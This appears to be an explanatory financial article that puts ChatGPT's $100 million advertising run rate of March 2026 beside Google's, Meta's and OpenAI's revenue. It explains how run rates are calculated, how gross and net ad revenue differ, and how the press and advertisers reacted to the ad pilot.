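# ChatGPT's $100 million advertising run rate compared with Google, Meta and OpenAI's total revenue

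## What a run rate measures, and how large Google's and Meta's advertising was before ChatGPT had ads

In March 2026, OpenAI said that advertising in its chatbot ChatGPT had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, about six weeks after the first ads appeared. In 2025, Google took in $294.7 billion from advertising and Meta took in $196.2 billion.

Google's and Meta's totals are sales they recorded over twelve months. OpenAI's figure is a run rate, the amount its ads would earn in a year if they kept selling at the pace of a short recent period. OpenAI had no full year of ad sales to report because its ad pilot, a limited test in the United States, had begun only on 9 February.

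### Run rate and recurring revenue

Annualizing is a multiplication. An employee on $4,000 a month has an annualized salary of $48,000, to take an example from the accountant Harold Averkamp, in *What is annualizing?* A company that does the same with its sales gets an annualized run rate:

run rate = revenue in a period × (12 ÷ number of months in the period)

According to First Round Review, a venture capital firm's magazine, a run rate is usually the latest month's revenue times 12 or the latest quarter's times 4, and is most useful for young companies without a full year of results. Multiplying a week's revenue by 52 or a day's by 365 follows the same rule.

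Suppose a recipe website starts selling ads in September. Its ad revenue is $10,000 that month, $12,000 in October, $15,000 in November and $20,000 in December, when people cook and shop for the holidays, and then falls to $13,000 in January. Its best day, in mid-December, brings in $1,500.

| Period used | Revenue in the period | Multiplied by | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $10,000 | 12 | $120,000 |
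| October to December | $47,000 | 4 | $188,000 |
| December | $20,000 | 12 | $240,000 |
| Best day in December | $1,500 | 365 | $547,500 |
| January | $13,000 | 12 | $156,000 |

By New Year's Eve the site has received $57,000 in all, and its owner could correctly calculate a run rate of $188,000, $240,000 or $547,500. These figures differ partly because of growth. December was a better month than October, so a run rate based on December alone is higher than one based on the quarter. If the growth is real and continues, even the higher number may turn out too low, as September's $120,000 did. The season also affects the figures. January's run rate is 35% below December's, though the site may not have lost any advertisers permanently. And the shorter the period, the more one exceptional day counts. The $3 billion figure for ChatGPT's ads in early December 2026 is based on one such day, Cyber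 Monday, which is among the busiest online shopping days of the year.

The payments company Stripe, in *Revenue run rate 101*, advises businesses to use several months or quarters of data for this reason. It also warns about one-time sales, because multiplying a month's revenue by twelve counts them twelve times. That warning probably matters for any new advertising product, since some of the first buyers will be spending money to test whether the ads work.

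Large, established businesses also quote run rates, and readers can check those against reported revenue. In *Q4 earnings call*, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, had an annual run rate of over $70 billion. Alphabet reported that Cloud brought in $17.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, and four times that is about $71 billion. The division's revenue for all of 2025 was $58.7 billion, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (the annual report that a listed company files with US regulators). The run rate was about $12 billion higher because Cloud was growing quickly. Its fourth-quarter revenue was 48% higher than a year earlier and well above the average for the quarters of 2025.

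The abbreviation ARR can stand for annualized run rate, as it does in Stripe's *What is annualised run rate (ARR)?*, or for annual recurring revenue, a narrower measure that counts only the yearly value of customers' current subscriptions. A customer who pays $20 a month for software will pay $20 again next month unless they cancel, so counting $240 for the year is fairly safe.

An advertiser who ran a campaign in March has usually promised nothing for April. Alphabet sells both ads and subscriptions, and it accounts for them differently. It spreads a subscription fee evenly over the period the fee covers. It books revenue from an ad meant to get a response when a user engages with the ad, and revenue from an ad meant to build a brand when the ad appears or a user views it. Google's advertisers do come back year after year, but they decide to each time. "Run rate" is therefore the accurate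 term for ChatGPT's ad figure, even where press accounts write ARR.

### How the two companies sell ads

Google and Meta sell most of their advertising through auctions that run in the fraction of a second before a page or feed loads. On Google Search, an advertiser picks keywords and sets the most it will pay for a click. When somebody types a matching query, Google's software ranks the competing ads by bid and expected quality, which includes how likely the user is to click. The advertiser pays only if the user clicks. On Meta, where there is no search query, advertisers describe the people they want to reach and the action they want, such as a purchase or an app download. Meta's software then weighs each bid by the estimated chance that the user will take that action.

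Both companies' ad revenue is a quantity times a price. Meta counts ad impressions (one impression is one showing of one ad to one user) and the average price per ad. Meta (2026) reported that impressions rose 12% in 2025 and the average price rose 9%. Together, these increases multiply revenue by 1.12 × 1.09 = 1.22, which matches the 22% growth in the company's ad revenue. Alphabet counts paid clicks on its own search pages and the cost per click. Clicks rose 6% and the cost per click rose 7%, which together give the 13% growth in its search ad revenue.

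Google and Meta were both still selling more ads while charging more for each one. Auctions help raise prices when more advertisers want the same space, and Alphabet says that millions of companies use its advertising products. A newcomer has to attract many advertisers before its own auctions can raise prices much.

Alphabet divides Google's advertising into three lines:

- *Google Search and other* covers ads on search results, including searches that reach Google through a partner's browser or toolbar, and ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store.
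- *YouTube ads* covers advertising on YouTube. YouTube's paid subscriptions are in another part of the accounts.
- *Google Network* covers ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps through its services AdMob, AdSense and Google Ad Manager.

The first line is the most like advertising in ChatGPT, because in both cases a person has just typed what they want to know. It is also the largest, at 76% of Google's ad revenue.

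### Advertising revenue in 2025

Google's $294.7 billion is rounded from the $294.691 billion in Alphabet's annual report, which Ernst & Young audited. Google's 2024 total was $264.6 billion. Meta's figures come from the results it published on 28 January 2026, which are unaudited, as quarterly results normally are. The last column of the table below shows each fourth-quarter figure multiplied by four to give a run rate.

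| Advertising revenue, $ billion | Full year 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Growth on a year earlier | Fourth quarter × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | 224.5 | 13% | 63.1 | 17% | 252.3 |
| YouTube ads | 40.4 | 12% | 11.4 | 9% | 45.5 |
| Google Network | 29.8 | −2% | 7.8 | −2% | 31.3 |
| Google, total | 294.7 | 11% | 82.3 | 14% | 329.1 |
| Meta | 196.2 | 22% | 58.1 | 24% | 232.5 |

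Meta's ad business was smaller than Google's but growing about twice as fast in percentage terms. It added $35.5 billion of ad revenue in 2025, while Google added $30.1 billion. Ads made up 98% of Meta's revenue and 73% of Alphabet's, which also has a cloud business and a large subscription business. An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in December 2025, so its ad revenue for the year was about $55 per daily user.

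The last column shows that a run rate can overstate annual revenue even for a mature business. Google's fourth quarter, annualized, is $34 billion more than Google earned from ads in 2025, and Meta's is $36 billion more than Meta earned. Part of the difference comes from growth and part from holiday shopping. Alphabet lists "traditional retail seasonality" among the causes of fluctuations in its ad revenue. Meta's forecast suggests how large the seasonal effect is. After a fourth quarter with total revenue of $59.9 billion, Meta told investors to expect between $53.5 billion and $56.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a drop of 6% to 11%, even though its business had just grown by more than a fifth in a year.

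Comparisons between ChatGPT's successive run rates need to account for the season, because the March 2026 figure came from the slow months after the holidays and the December figure came from the peak of the shopping season.

Elections have a similar effect on a longer cycle. YouTube's growth slowed to 8.7% in the fourth quarter, down about five percentage points from a year before. The trade publication Marketing Dive reported that Google's executives attributed the slowdown to the political advertising of late 2024, which had made the earlier quarter unusually strong.

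Google's and Meta's totals are also worldwide, while the ChatGPT pilot ran only in the United States. Alphabet does not split its ad revenue by country in its annual report, but US customers provided 48% of its revenue from all sources. If its ad revenue is split in roughly the same way, Google's American ad business brought in something like $140 billion in 2025, about half the worldwide figure.

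### Gross and net revenue

Google pays part of the $294.7 billion to the companies that bring it traffic. Alphabet calls these payments traffic acquisition costs. They go to the browser makers, phone manufacturers, mobile carriers and software developers that give people access to Google's search engine, and to the websites and apps in the Google Network that show Google's ads.

When an advertiser pays Google $1 for an ad on a newspaper's website, Google passes most of that dollar to the newspaper. Google is reporting gross revenue if it records the full $1 as revenue and the newspaper's share as a cost, and net revenue if it records only what it keeps. The profit is the same either way, but gross revenue can be two or more times net revenue.

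Accounting rules require a company to report revenue gross if it controls what it sells before the customer gets it, and net if it doesn't. Alphabet generally reports ads on its network gross, reasoning that it alone can sell the ad space, has the main responsibility to the advertiser and has a say in the price. For apps sold in the Google Play store, it reports only its fee, since it sees its role as bringing the developer and buyer together.

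In 2025 Alphabet paid $59.9 billion in traffic acquisition costs, or 20.3% of its advertising revenue, leaving $234.8 billion. Google keeps less than that from ads because it also pays the suppliers of YouTube's videos, and those payments are on a separate line. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* classes them as content acquisition costs and confirms that YouTube's ad revenue is also mostly reported gross.

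Financial news reports use both versions, sometimes for the same quarter. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) gives Alphabet's fourth-quarter sales as $97.23 billion "excluding partner payouts", while the company's headline figure was $113.8 billion. The difference is the quarter's $16.6 billion in traffic acquisition costs.

Meta shows its ads mainly inside its own apps, and its results have no line for traffic acquisition costs. Google's advertising revenue is $98.5 billion larger than Meta's before subtracting payments to partners and $38.6 billion larger after. Whether to subtract them hardly matters for the comparison with ChatGPT, since Google's partner payments in 2025 alone were about 600 times $100 million. It matters more once a challenger's revenue reaches the billions, and for any estimate of Google's market share.

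### The share of world advertising

The best estimate for 2025 comes from WARC, a marketing research company that collects data from 100 national markets. WARC's *Global Ad Market Prospects Upgraded To 8.9% (US$1.19trn)* (2025) puts the combined share of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at 56.1% of the year's advertising spending outside China, or $556.6 billion. Forecasters often exclude China because Google's search engine and Meta's apps are blocked there, although Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on both to reach customers abroad. With China included, world spending was $1.19 trillion and the three companies' share was about 47%.

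WARC published this estimate on 11 December 2025, before the companies had reported their final quarter, but it fits what they later announced. Google's and Meta's reported ad revenue totalled $490.9 billion, which leaves about $66 billion of WARC's total for Amazon. The figures fit only if WARC counts Google's revenue before payments to partners, so some of the 56.1% is money Google passed on to newspapers, app makers and phone manufacturers.

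WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), from the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, puts the same three companies' share of the market at 57.6%, close to the 58.0% WARC had predicted for 2026. Their share five years earlier was 43.8%, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026), which uses WPP Media's numbers. No traditional media owner remains among the world's ten largest sellers of advertising.

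WARC attributes the concentration to a loop in which large companies can afford more research, which makes their ads work better and brings in more advertisers. Its example is Meta, which it says puts roughly 30% of its quarterly earnings back into research and development. "Earnings" must mean revenue here, since Meta spent $57.4 billion on research and development in 2025, which was 29% of its revenue and nearly as much as its net income. The loop plausibly explains why the leaders stay ahead, but WARC does not test it in its forecast against other explanations, such as the number of people who use these products every day.

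According to the same forecast, spending on display ads across the open web has been falling. Google's ad revenue from its network of outside websites, the only shrinking line in its accounts, was heading for a third year of decline. A few newer platforms, including TikTok and Reddit, were growing faster than the big three from a much lower base. WARC expects TikTok, the most successful of these, to earn $45.2 billion from ads in 2027, which would be less than a fifth of Meta's advertising revenue that year.

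## March 2026: the $100 million figure set beside Google, Meta and OpenAI's own revenue

ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go tiers. Go is the cheapest paid plan, at $8 a month in the US according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Labelled ads appeared below the chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Somebody researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18.

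OpenAI put its advertising business together quickly. On 2 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped all work on advertising so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, which was losing ground to Google's Gemini. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, dates the reversal to 16 January 2026, when OpenAI announced the ad test. The first ads ran 24 days later.

On 26 March an OpenAI spokesperson gave the first sales figure for ChatGPT's US ad pilot. Reuters reported that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of its launch (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers, that roughly 85% of users were eligible to see ads, and that fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had also "signaled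 interest", which does not commit them to buying ads. OpenAI planned to extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand within weeks. In April it planned to open a self-serve system, which lets advertisers buy ads online without a sales team.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) repeated the figure when it announced a $122 billion funding round, calling it "more than $100 million in ARR", a looser name for the same run rate. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*, OpenAI was still asking advertisers for insertion orders, which set a campaign's dates, terms and spending.

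Neither statement gives the period that OpenAI annualized. OpenAI had only six weeks of sales and could have used a month, a week or one good day. Outsiders had little to check the figure against, because OpenAI barred advertisers in the pilot from discussing prices or results in public.

### From a yearly pace to money received

A pace of $100 million a year is $8.3 million a month, or about $274,000 a day. If the ads had sold at that pace from the first day, 9 February, they would have brought in about $12 million by the announcement 45 days later, on 26 March.

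The real amount was almost certainly lower, because sales had to climb to the $100 million pace. A steady climb from zero would have produced about half as much, or $6 million. There is some evidence that sales started slowly. PPC Land reported that around 20 February the search analysis firm Adthena put more than 500 prompts to ChatGPT and found ads in roughly 0.8% of the answers. That is only about four ads, too few to measure the rate precisely, but it suggests that most conversations had none.

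Some coverage treated the annual run rate as money already received. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said OpenAI had "banked" over $100 million after six weeks. The headline of Campaign Asia's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks* gives the same impression, although the article uses the word "annualised". If OpenAI had received $100 million in 45 days, its annual run rate would have been about $811 million, eight times what it announced.

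### The ratios

Dividing $100 million by a larger business's annual revenue gives the share, and multiplying that share by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the time the business takes to bring in $100 million. Google's 2025 advertising revenue was $294.7 billion, so the share is 0.1 ÷ 294.7 = 0.00034, or 0.034%, and the time is 0.00034 × 8,760 hours, or about three hours.

| Compared with | Amount, $ billion | $100 million as a share | Time to reach $100 million |
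|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ad revenue in 2025 | 294.7 | 0.034% | 3 hours |
| Meta's ad revenue in 2025 | 196.2 | 0.051% | 4.5 hours |
| Increase in Google's ad revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 30.1 | 0.33% | 29 hours |
| Increase in Meta's ad revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 35.5 | 0.28% | 25 hours |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of February 2026 | 25 | 0.40% | 35 hours |

In 2025, Google sold as much advertising every three hours, on average, as the ChatGPT pilot was on track to sell in a year.

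The two rows on growth are more useful for judging whether ChatGPT was catching up. Google's yearly ad revenue rose by $100 million about every 29 hours during 2025, or $3.7 billion every 45 days. Meta's rose by $4.4 billion every 45 days. ChatGPT's ad run rate rose from zero to $0.1 billion in about the same time, so both incumbents were still increasing their lead in dollars. Percentage growth is inconclusive this early because any business that starts from zero has an enormous growth rate in its first weeks.

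### OpenAI's own revenue

The $25 billion in the last row is a run rate, like the ad figure, so the two can be compared directly. It comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited one person familiar with the number. Reuters repeated it in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (Parashuraman, 2026) but could not verify it. By this account, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and grew by 17% in two months. OpenAI itself said at the end of March that it was generating $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Ads were about 0.4% of either total.

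The ads are also small compared with OpenAI's recent growth. Its total run rate rose by $3.6 billion in January and February, when ads had barely begun. That increase is 36 times the $100 million ad run rate in late March.

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, which credits CNBC's sources. That total is consistent with a run rate of $21.4 billion at the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had put annualized revenue at roughly $6 billion a year earlier. A run rate that rose in a straight line from $6 billion to $21.4 billion would have averaged $13.7 billion over the year. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* mistakes the year-end run rate for the year's revenue when it reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025.

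Dividing the $100 million run rate by OpenAI's $13.1 billion in revenue gives 0.8%, twice the share in the table. But this share means little, because it compares a run rate from March 2026 with revenue from a year when ChatGPT had no ads.

A June report allowed a better check on the 0.4%. Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, put OpenAI's revenue for January to March at $5.7 billion, based on documents the company had shared with shareholders. Ads ran on 51 days of that quarter. At the $100 million pace throughout, they would have brought in $14 million, or 0.25% of the quarter's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* lists the ad tests among the sources of OpenAI's growth that quarter, alongside its coding agent Codex and sales to companies, but the ads' contribution must have been tiny. OpenAI also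 spent $3.7 billion more cash than it took in during the quarter, and a full year of ads at the March pace would have covered about two and a half days of that shortfall.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $5.7 billion casts a little doubt on the $25 billion run rate, which equals about $2.1 billion a month. If February and March had both reached that level, and January had only matched the pace of late December, the quarter's revenue would have been almost $6 billion. Perhaps The Information's source had annualized a few strong weeks. Multiplying the quarterly figure by four gives $22.8 billion, which would raise the ads' share of revenue only from 0.40% to 0.44%.

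OpenAI gets its revenue from consumers, mostly through ChatGPT subscriptions, and from enterprises, meaning companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff or build products on OpenAI's models. Friar put the split at about 60% consumer and 40% enterprise, The Daily Upside reported. OpenAI's own post gave the enterprise share as "more than 40%" and expected the two halves to be equal by the end of 2026. (The forecast to investors that CGTN (2026) reported in February had them nearly equal in 2030, which is compatible with equality coming sooner.)

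Applying Friar's split to $25 billion gives about $15 billion from consumers and $10 billion from enterprises. Ads presumably count as consumer revenue, and were about 0.7% of it. Just over a million more Go subscribers paying the US price would also bring in $100 million a year, and ChatGPT already had more than 50 million subscribers across its plans.

### Counting only the United States

Comparing a test in one country with two worldwide businesses is somewhat unfair. The United States accounted for 48% of Alphabet's total revenue in 2025. If it accounted for the same share of Google's ad revenue, Google's American advertising was worth about $142 billion that year, and ChatGPT's $100 million run rate was 0.07% of that. A US share a few points higher or lower would not change that percentage much.

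Meta reported US revenue of $74.8 billion for 2025 in its annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), and nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. ChatGPT's $100 million advertising run rate was 0.13% of Meta's US revenue.

Meta sorts this revenue by the advertiser's address, while OpenAI defined its pilot by where users were. If a Chinese retailer pays to reach shoppers in Ohio, Meta counts the sale as Asian revenue. Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2025) seems to sort revenue by users' location instead. It lists $36.4 billion of advertising revenue for Asia-Pacific in the year to September 2025, while Meta's annual report lists $53.8 billion of total revenue for the region in calendar 2025, and the different dates can't explain so large a gap. Stock Analysis puts the United States and Canada at $80.6 billion, which slightly lowers ChatGPT's $100 million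 as a share of Meta's revenue there, to 0.12%.

Counting only American ad sales therefore roughly doubles ChatGPT's ad revenue as a percentage of Google's, and multiplies it by about two and a half as a percentage of Meta's. Google still took only about six hours to sell $100 million of ads in the United States, and Meta about twelve. With roughly 340 million people in the country, annual ad revenue per person is about $420 for Google, $220 for Meta and 29 cents for ChatGPT.

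### Comparing a pace with booked revenue

The table also compares ChatGPT's advertising run rate in March 2026 with Google's and Meta's revenue for all of 2025. This favors ChatGPT, because both companies had grown by March.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $56.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when the pilot ran, up 33% from a year earlier and near the top of its forecast range. Multiplied by four, that is $225 billion. ChatGPT's $100 million advertising run rate was 0.044% of that amount, compared with 0.051% of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue. The quarterly figure includes revenue from devices and other products, but too little to affect the comparison.

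Meta took in about $28 billion over the pilot's first 45 days, based on its average daily revenue for the quarter. ChatGPT's ads likely earned at most $12 million in that time, an amount Meta took in every 28 minutes. Meta's revenue was also running about $155 million a day higher than a year earlier, so its extra revenue on an average day exceeded the $100 million that ChatGPT's ads were on course to bring in over a year.

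Still, the run rate is the better guide to the size of ChatGPT's ad business in March. Counting only the money received would make the business look smaller because the ads started in February, regardless of how well they were selling.

### Revenue per user

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users worldwide in March. Divided among all of them, $100 million is 11 cents each per year, compared with about $55 for each of Meta's daily users. Most of them lived outside the United States, though, so they could not have seen an ad. OpenAI did not publish a count of American users with its March figures. If one in ten weekly users was American (a guess, to show the scale), the pilot's run rate was about $1.10 a year per American user.

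The price of an ad allows a comparison that doesn't depend on this guess. Advertisers in the pilot paid about $60 per thousand impressions, PPC Land reported, or 6 cents each time a user saw an ad. A user who saw one ad a day would bring in $22 a year. Meta makes $55 a year from an average user, or 15 cents a day, so a ChatGPT user would have to see about two and a half ads a day at the pilot's price to bring in as much.

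That is the most favorable comparison for OpenAI in the March figures. PPC Land puts the pilot's price at more than three times the usual price on Meta's platforms, which implies that Meta charges less than $20 per thousand impressions and needs at least seven or eight impressions to earn its 15 cents. ChatGPT could in principle match Meta's revenue per user with far fewer ads, but it would have to keep charging $60. Meta's $55 average also includes many users in poorer countries, where ads are cheaper, so Meta earns considerably more than that from an American user.

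### What more ads could have brought in

The spokesperson argued that there was "considerable room" to earn more from the same people, since 85% of users were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day.

How many more people the ads could reach depends on whether the 20% is a share of eligible users or of all users. Campaign Asia took it to be a share of the eligible Free and Go users in the United States. In that case, showing an ad to every eligible user every day would reach at least five times as many people. If it is a share of all Free and Go users, as the Reuters wording allows, the multiple is at least 85 ÷ 20, or 4.25. The multiple would be higher if "fewer than 20%" meant 12%, for example, and OpenAI could also show each person several ads a day. But the multiple could be lower if the base includes people who use ChatGPT only once or twice a week, because OpenAI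 can't reach all of them daily.

If ChatGPT showed five times as many ads and each earned as much as before, they would bring in $500 million a year. That is 0.17% of Google's 2025 ad revenue, 0.25% of Meta's, 0.35% of Google's estimated US ad revenue, and 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The low number of ads therefore explains only a small part of ChatGPT's gap with Google and Meta.

Even the $500 million figure assumes that OpenAI could sell five times as many ads at the same price. At $60 per thousand, $274,000 a day pays for about 4.6 million ads, so OpenAI would have to sell about 23 million a day. There was probably some unmet demand. The pilot's minimum commitment was $200,000, so 600 advertisers at that minimum would have pledged $120 million, ten times what the ads could have earned by 26 March. Either many advertisers had joined on easier terms, or most of the pledged money was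 unspent because OpenAI had not yet shown enough ads. In the second case, OpenAI could have shown more ads for a while without cutting its price.

But at $500 million a year, $120 million lasts less than three months. After that, OpenAI would need larger budgets from the same advertisers or many new advertisers, and the early buyers had little evidence for deciding whether to spend more. ChatGPT had no pixel, the code on a shop's website that records whether someone who clicked an ad then bought something. Early testers received weekly spreadsheets of impressions and clicks.

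The available sales data was mixed. Criteo, an advertising technology company that joined the pilot in March, looked at 500 retailers and found that visitors from chatbots such as ChatGPT were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as visitors referred from elsewhere. Walmart found that products offered for sale inside ChatGPT sold at a third of the rate of those that required a click through to its website. These results could both be true if chatbot users are keen shoppers who prefer to pay on a shop's own site, though PPC Land calls them a contradiction. Neither was a test of ads, so a retailer deciding whether to renew a $200,000 campaign would have learned little from them about what the campaign had sold.

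The price could also fall. Sixty dollars per thousand impressions is comparable to what advertisers pay for American football broadcasts, and the first buyers included large companies that can afford to experiment, such as Target, Ford and Adobe. If OpenAI had to cut the price to $20, near Meta's level, showing five times as many ads would raise revenue only from $100 million to about $167 million a year.

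In April, OpenAI introduced per-click pricing for some ads in response to complaints about limited performance data, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. Under the earlier pricing, OpenAI earned $60 per thousand impressions whether or not anyone clicked. At a hypothetical $3 per click, it would need 20 clicks per thousand impressions to earn the same amount.

Additional ads would probably go to less suitable conversations. OpenAI matches ads to topics, and a user comparing tents is a better prospect for an outdoor shop than a user asking for help with a history essay. If the pilot reached shoppers first, much of the remaining ad space was in conversations like the one about the essay. Users might also react differently to more ads. OpenAI reported no effect on trust and few dismissals of ads, but it measured both while most people saw no ad on most days. Free users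 who tire of ads can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

Other changes could raise the revenue from each ad. Self-serve buying lets small companies compete for the same space, and better measurement would give advertisers a reason to bid more. If the number of ads rose fivefold and the revenue from each one doubled, ChatGPT's advertising run rate would be $1 billion a year, about a third of 1% of what Google earned from advertising in 2025.

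## March to May 2026: how the financial press read the figure

Journalists drew different conclusions from the $100 million run rate. The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, found it small compared with Google's ad sales and OpenAI's costs, while Reuters emphasized how quickly the ads had begun to sell. EMARKETER, a market research company, doubted that the ads worked. A few outlets mistakenly treated the $100 million as money OpenAI had already received.

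### Big Tech's dominance and OpenAI's costs

The Daily Upside called the figure "an impressive zero-to-60 metric" but said that Big Tech dominates digital advertising, with Google selling more than $80 billion of ads a quarter. It added that ChatGPT's ads do little for OpenAI's finances.

The Google figure was correct for the latest quarter with published results. Alphabet (2026) reported $82.3 billion in Google ad revenue for the last three months of 2025. That was the holiday quarter, and the other three quarters of the year averaged $70.8 billion. Alphabet (2026) later reported $77.3 billion for the quarter in which the ChatGPT pilot began. So "more than $80 billion" slightly overstates Google's usual quarter, but correcting it barely changes the comparison with OpenAI.

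The newsletter cites CNBC's report that OpenAI expected to spend around $600 billion on compute (the chips and data centers that train and run its models) through 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $120 billion a year. At the March pace, ads would bring in $100 million a year, enough to cover about seven hours of that spending.

The Daily Upside also describes the $600 billion as a reduction from $1.4 trillion. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, says the $1.4 trillion covered commitments for "the coming years", so part of the apparent cut may be due to the $600 billion covering a shorter period.

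Compute spending is also a poor measure of losses, because OpenAI expects its revenue to pay for much of it. Cash burn, the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in, is a better measure. Fortune (2025) cited a forecast that OpenAI would burn $115 billion through 2029. Ads at $100 million a year from 2026 through 2029 would bring in $400 million before costs, or 0.35% of that. The forecast predates some of OpenAI's largest computing deals, so the real share is probably lower.

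Some reports confuse total spending with cash burn. The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) gives revenue of $13 billion for 2025 and says OpenAI "spent $8 billion". Those figures would make the company very profitable, but the $8 billion is almost certainly cash burn.

The Daily Upside's list of OpenAI's cutbacks included the recent closure of Sora, its video-generating app, which by one estimate cost around $15 million a day to run. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in about $274,000 a day. If the estimate is roughly right, closing Sora helped OpenAI's finances about 55 times as much as the ads did, not counting any revenue Sora brought in.

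### Speed and demand

Babu wrote in the Reuters report that the spokesperson was pointing to "robust early demand". OpenAI called the early results "encouraging" in its own update the same day, but it based this assessment on users' reactions, which are weak evidence of demand from advertisers.

By contrast, CNBC had reported six days earlier that the test was moving more slowly than people in the advertising industry had expected, according to Digital Today. Some brands had committed $200,000 to $250,000 and were unlikely to spend it all by the end of March. OpenAI said it was going slowly on purpose.

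Both reports could be true if advertisers wanted more ads than OpenAI was willing to show. Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, from May, supports that explanation. One advertiser had committed $250,000 but spent only $2,500 in four weeks. An agency executive said almost nothing happened for close to a month after the first ads went live. OpenAI screened out sensitive conversations, looked for ads relevant to the rest, and only then ran an auction, so many conversations got no ad.

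These accounts are hard to reconcile with the run rate. Divided among 600 advertisers, $100 million a year is about $3,200 each per week, but the advertiser with the $250,000 commitment was spending about $625 a week. A senior agency executive told Digiday that until mid-April OpenAI could spend only about $100 of each client's budget per week. If that had been true of all 600 advertisers, ChatGPT's ads would have earned about $3 million a year.

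Several explanations are possible. The advertisers who complained were probably among the worst served, and a few large brands may have accounted for most of the sales. Sales may also have jumped just before the announcement, in which case OpenAI could have annualized a few good days. OpenAI may even have counted signed commitments instead of ads shown, as the term "ARR" might allow, although none of the coverage reports that it did.

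Demand also depended on how much advertisers had to commit. Phillip Thune, who runs the search analysis firm Adthena, told Digiday that OpenAI had approached a growing number of his roughly 400 clients and asked for at least $250,000. Some agreed. Most declined, but Thune expected them to join once they could do so without a large commitment.

By late April the price of ChatGPT ads was falling too. In Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s ads pilot is getting more accessible to some advertisers* (2026), two agency executives said a thousand impressions could cost as little as $15, down from $60 at launch. Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, said that $60 was now the maximum bid in an auction and that some ads sold for less.

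An auction price usually falls that far below the maximum when few advertisers are competing for each slot. So although demand for a place in the test was strong, there was probably much less demand for large amounts of ad space at $60.

### What the advertisers objected to

EMARKETER published two skeptical articles in March. Much of their evidence came from The Information, which had interviewed people involved in the first campaigns. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users* and its later article on the $100 million figure report four complaints:

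- Advertisers had no automated way to buy ads and had to deal with OpenAI through spreadsheets, emails and phone calls.
- OpenAI told them little beyond how often people saw or clicked an ad. Two agency executives could not show that the ads had produced any measurable business result.
- ChatGPT showed the ads too rarely for advertisers to judge their effect.
- Sam Huston of the agency DEPT said that OpenAI's process for placing ads lacked transparency.

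EMARKETER also compared a click rate "as low as 0.91%" on chatbot ads with a 6.4% benchmark for Google search. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* traces both numbers to Adthena. The 0.91% came from one Adthena client, and the 6.4% was the Google benchmark for that client's sector. The Keyword, a marketing news site, later presented 0.91% as the rate for ChatGPT's ads in general, though one advertiser's result is not enough to establish that.

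Even for that client, the low click-through rate does not mean the ads failed. At $60 per thousand impressions, a rate of 0.91% works out at about $6.60 per click. Whether that is expensive depends on how much people buy after clicking, which advertisers had almost no way to find out in March.

EMARKETER mentions OpenAI's request for insertion orders in the same article, but does not say that advertisers objected to it. The orders covered about two months. According to The Keyword, Jai Amin, an executive at the agency Jellyfish, took the request as a sign that OpenAI was moving from experiments to a longer-term business.

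In May, Digiday reported complaints that OpenAI had required spending commitments and then failed to use the money. One agency called the minimums "smoke and mirrors in hindsight", because there had never been enough ad space to spend them on. When advertisers asked OpenAI to release their unspent budgets, its staff struggled to see why they should, and agencies had to move clients in and out of the pilot to free the money. Some large advertisers told their agencies that they would not return without a trusted intermediary.

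These complaints made it less certain that advertisers would buy again, but some were willing to pay without proof that the ads worked. In *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (Gray, 2026), Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, said the benefit was "in being first, not being efficient".

OpenAI dealt with several of the objections in May. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced self-serve buying and more measurement tools. Axios reported that the company was also dropping its minimum spend, which had already fallen to $50,000. Four of the seven executives who spoke to Digiday that month were seeing more ads and spending more. One agency's client found the ads nearly as efficient as Google ads on searches that don't name a brand.

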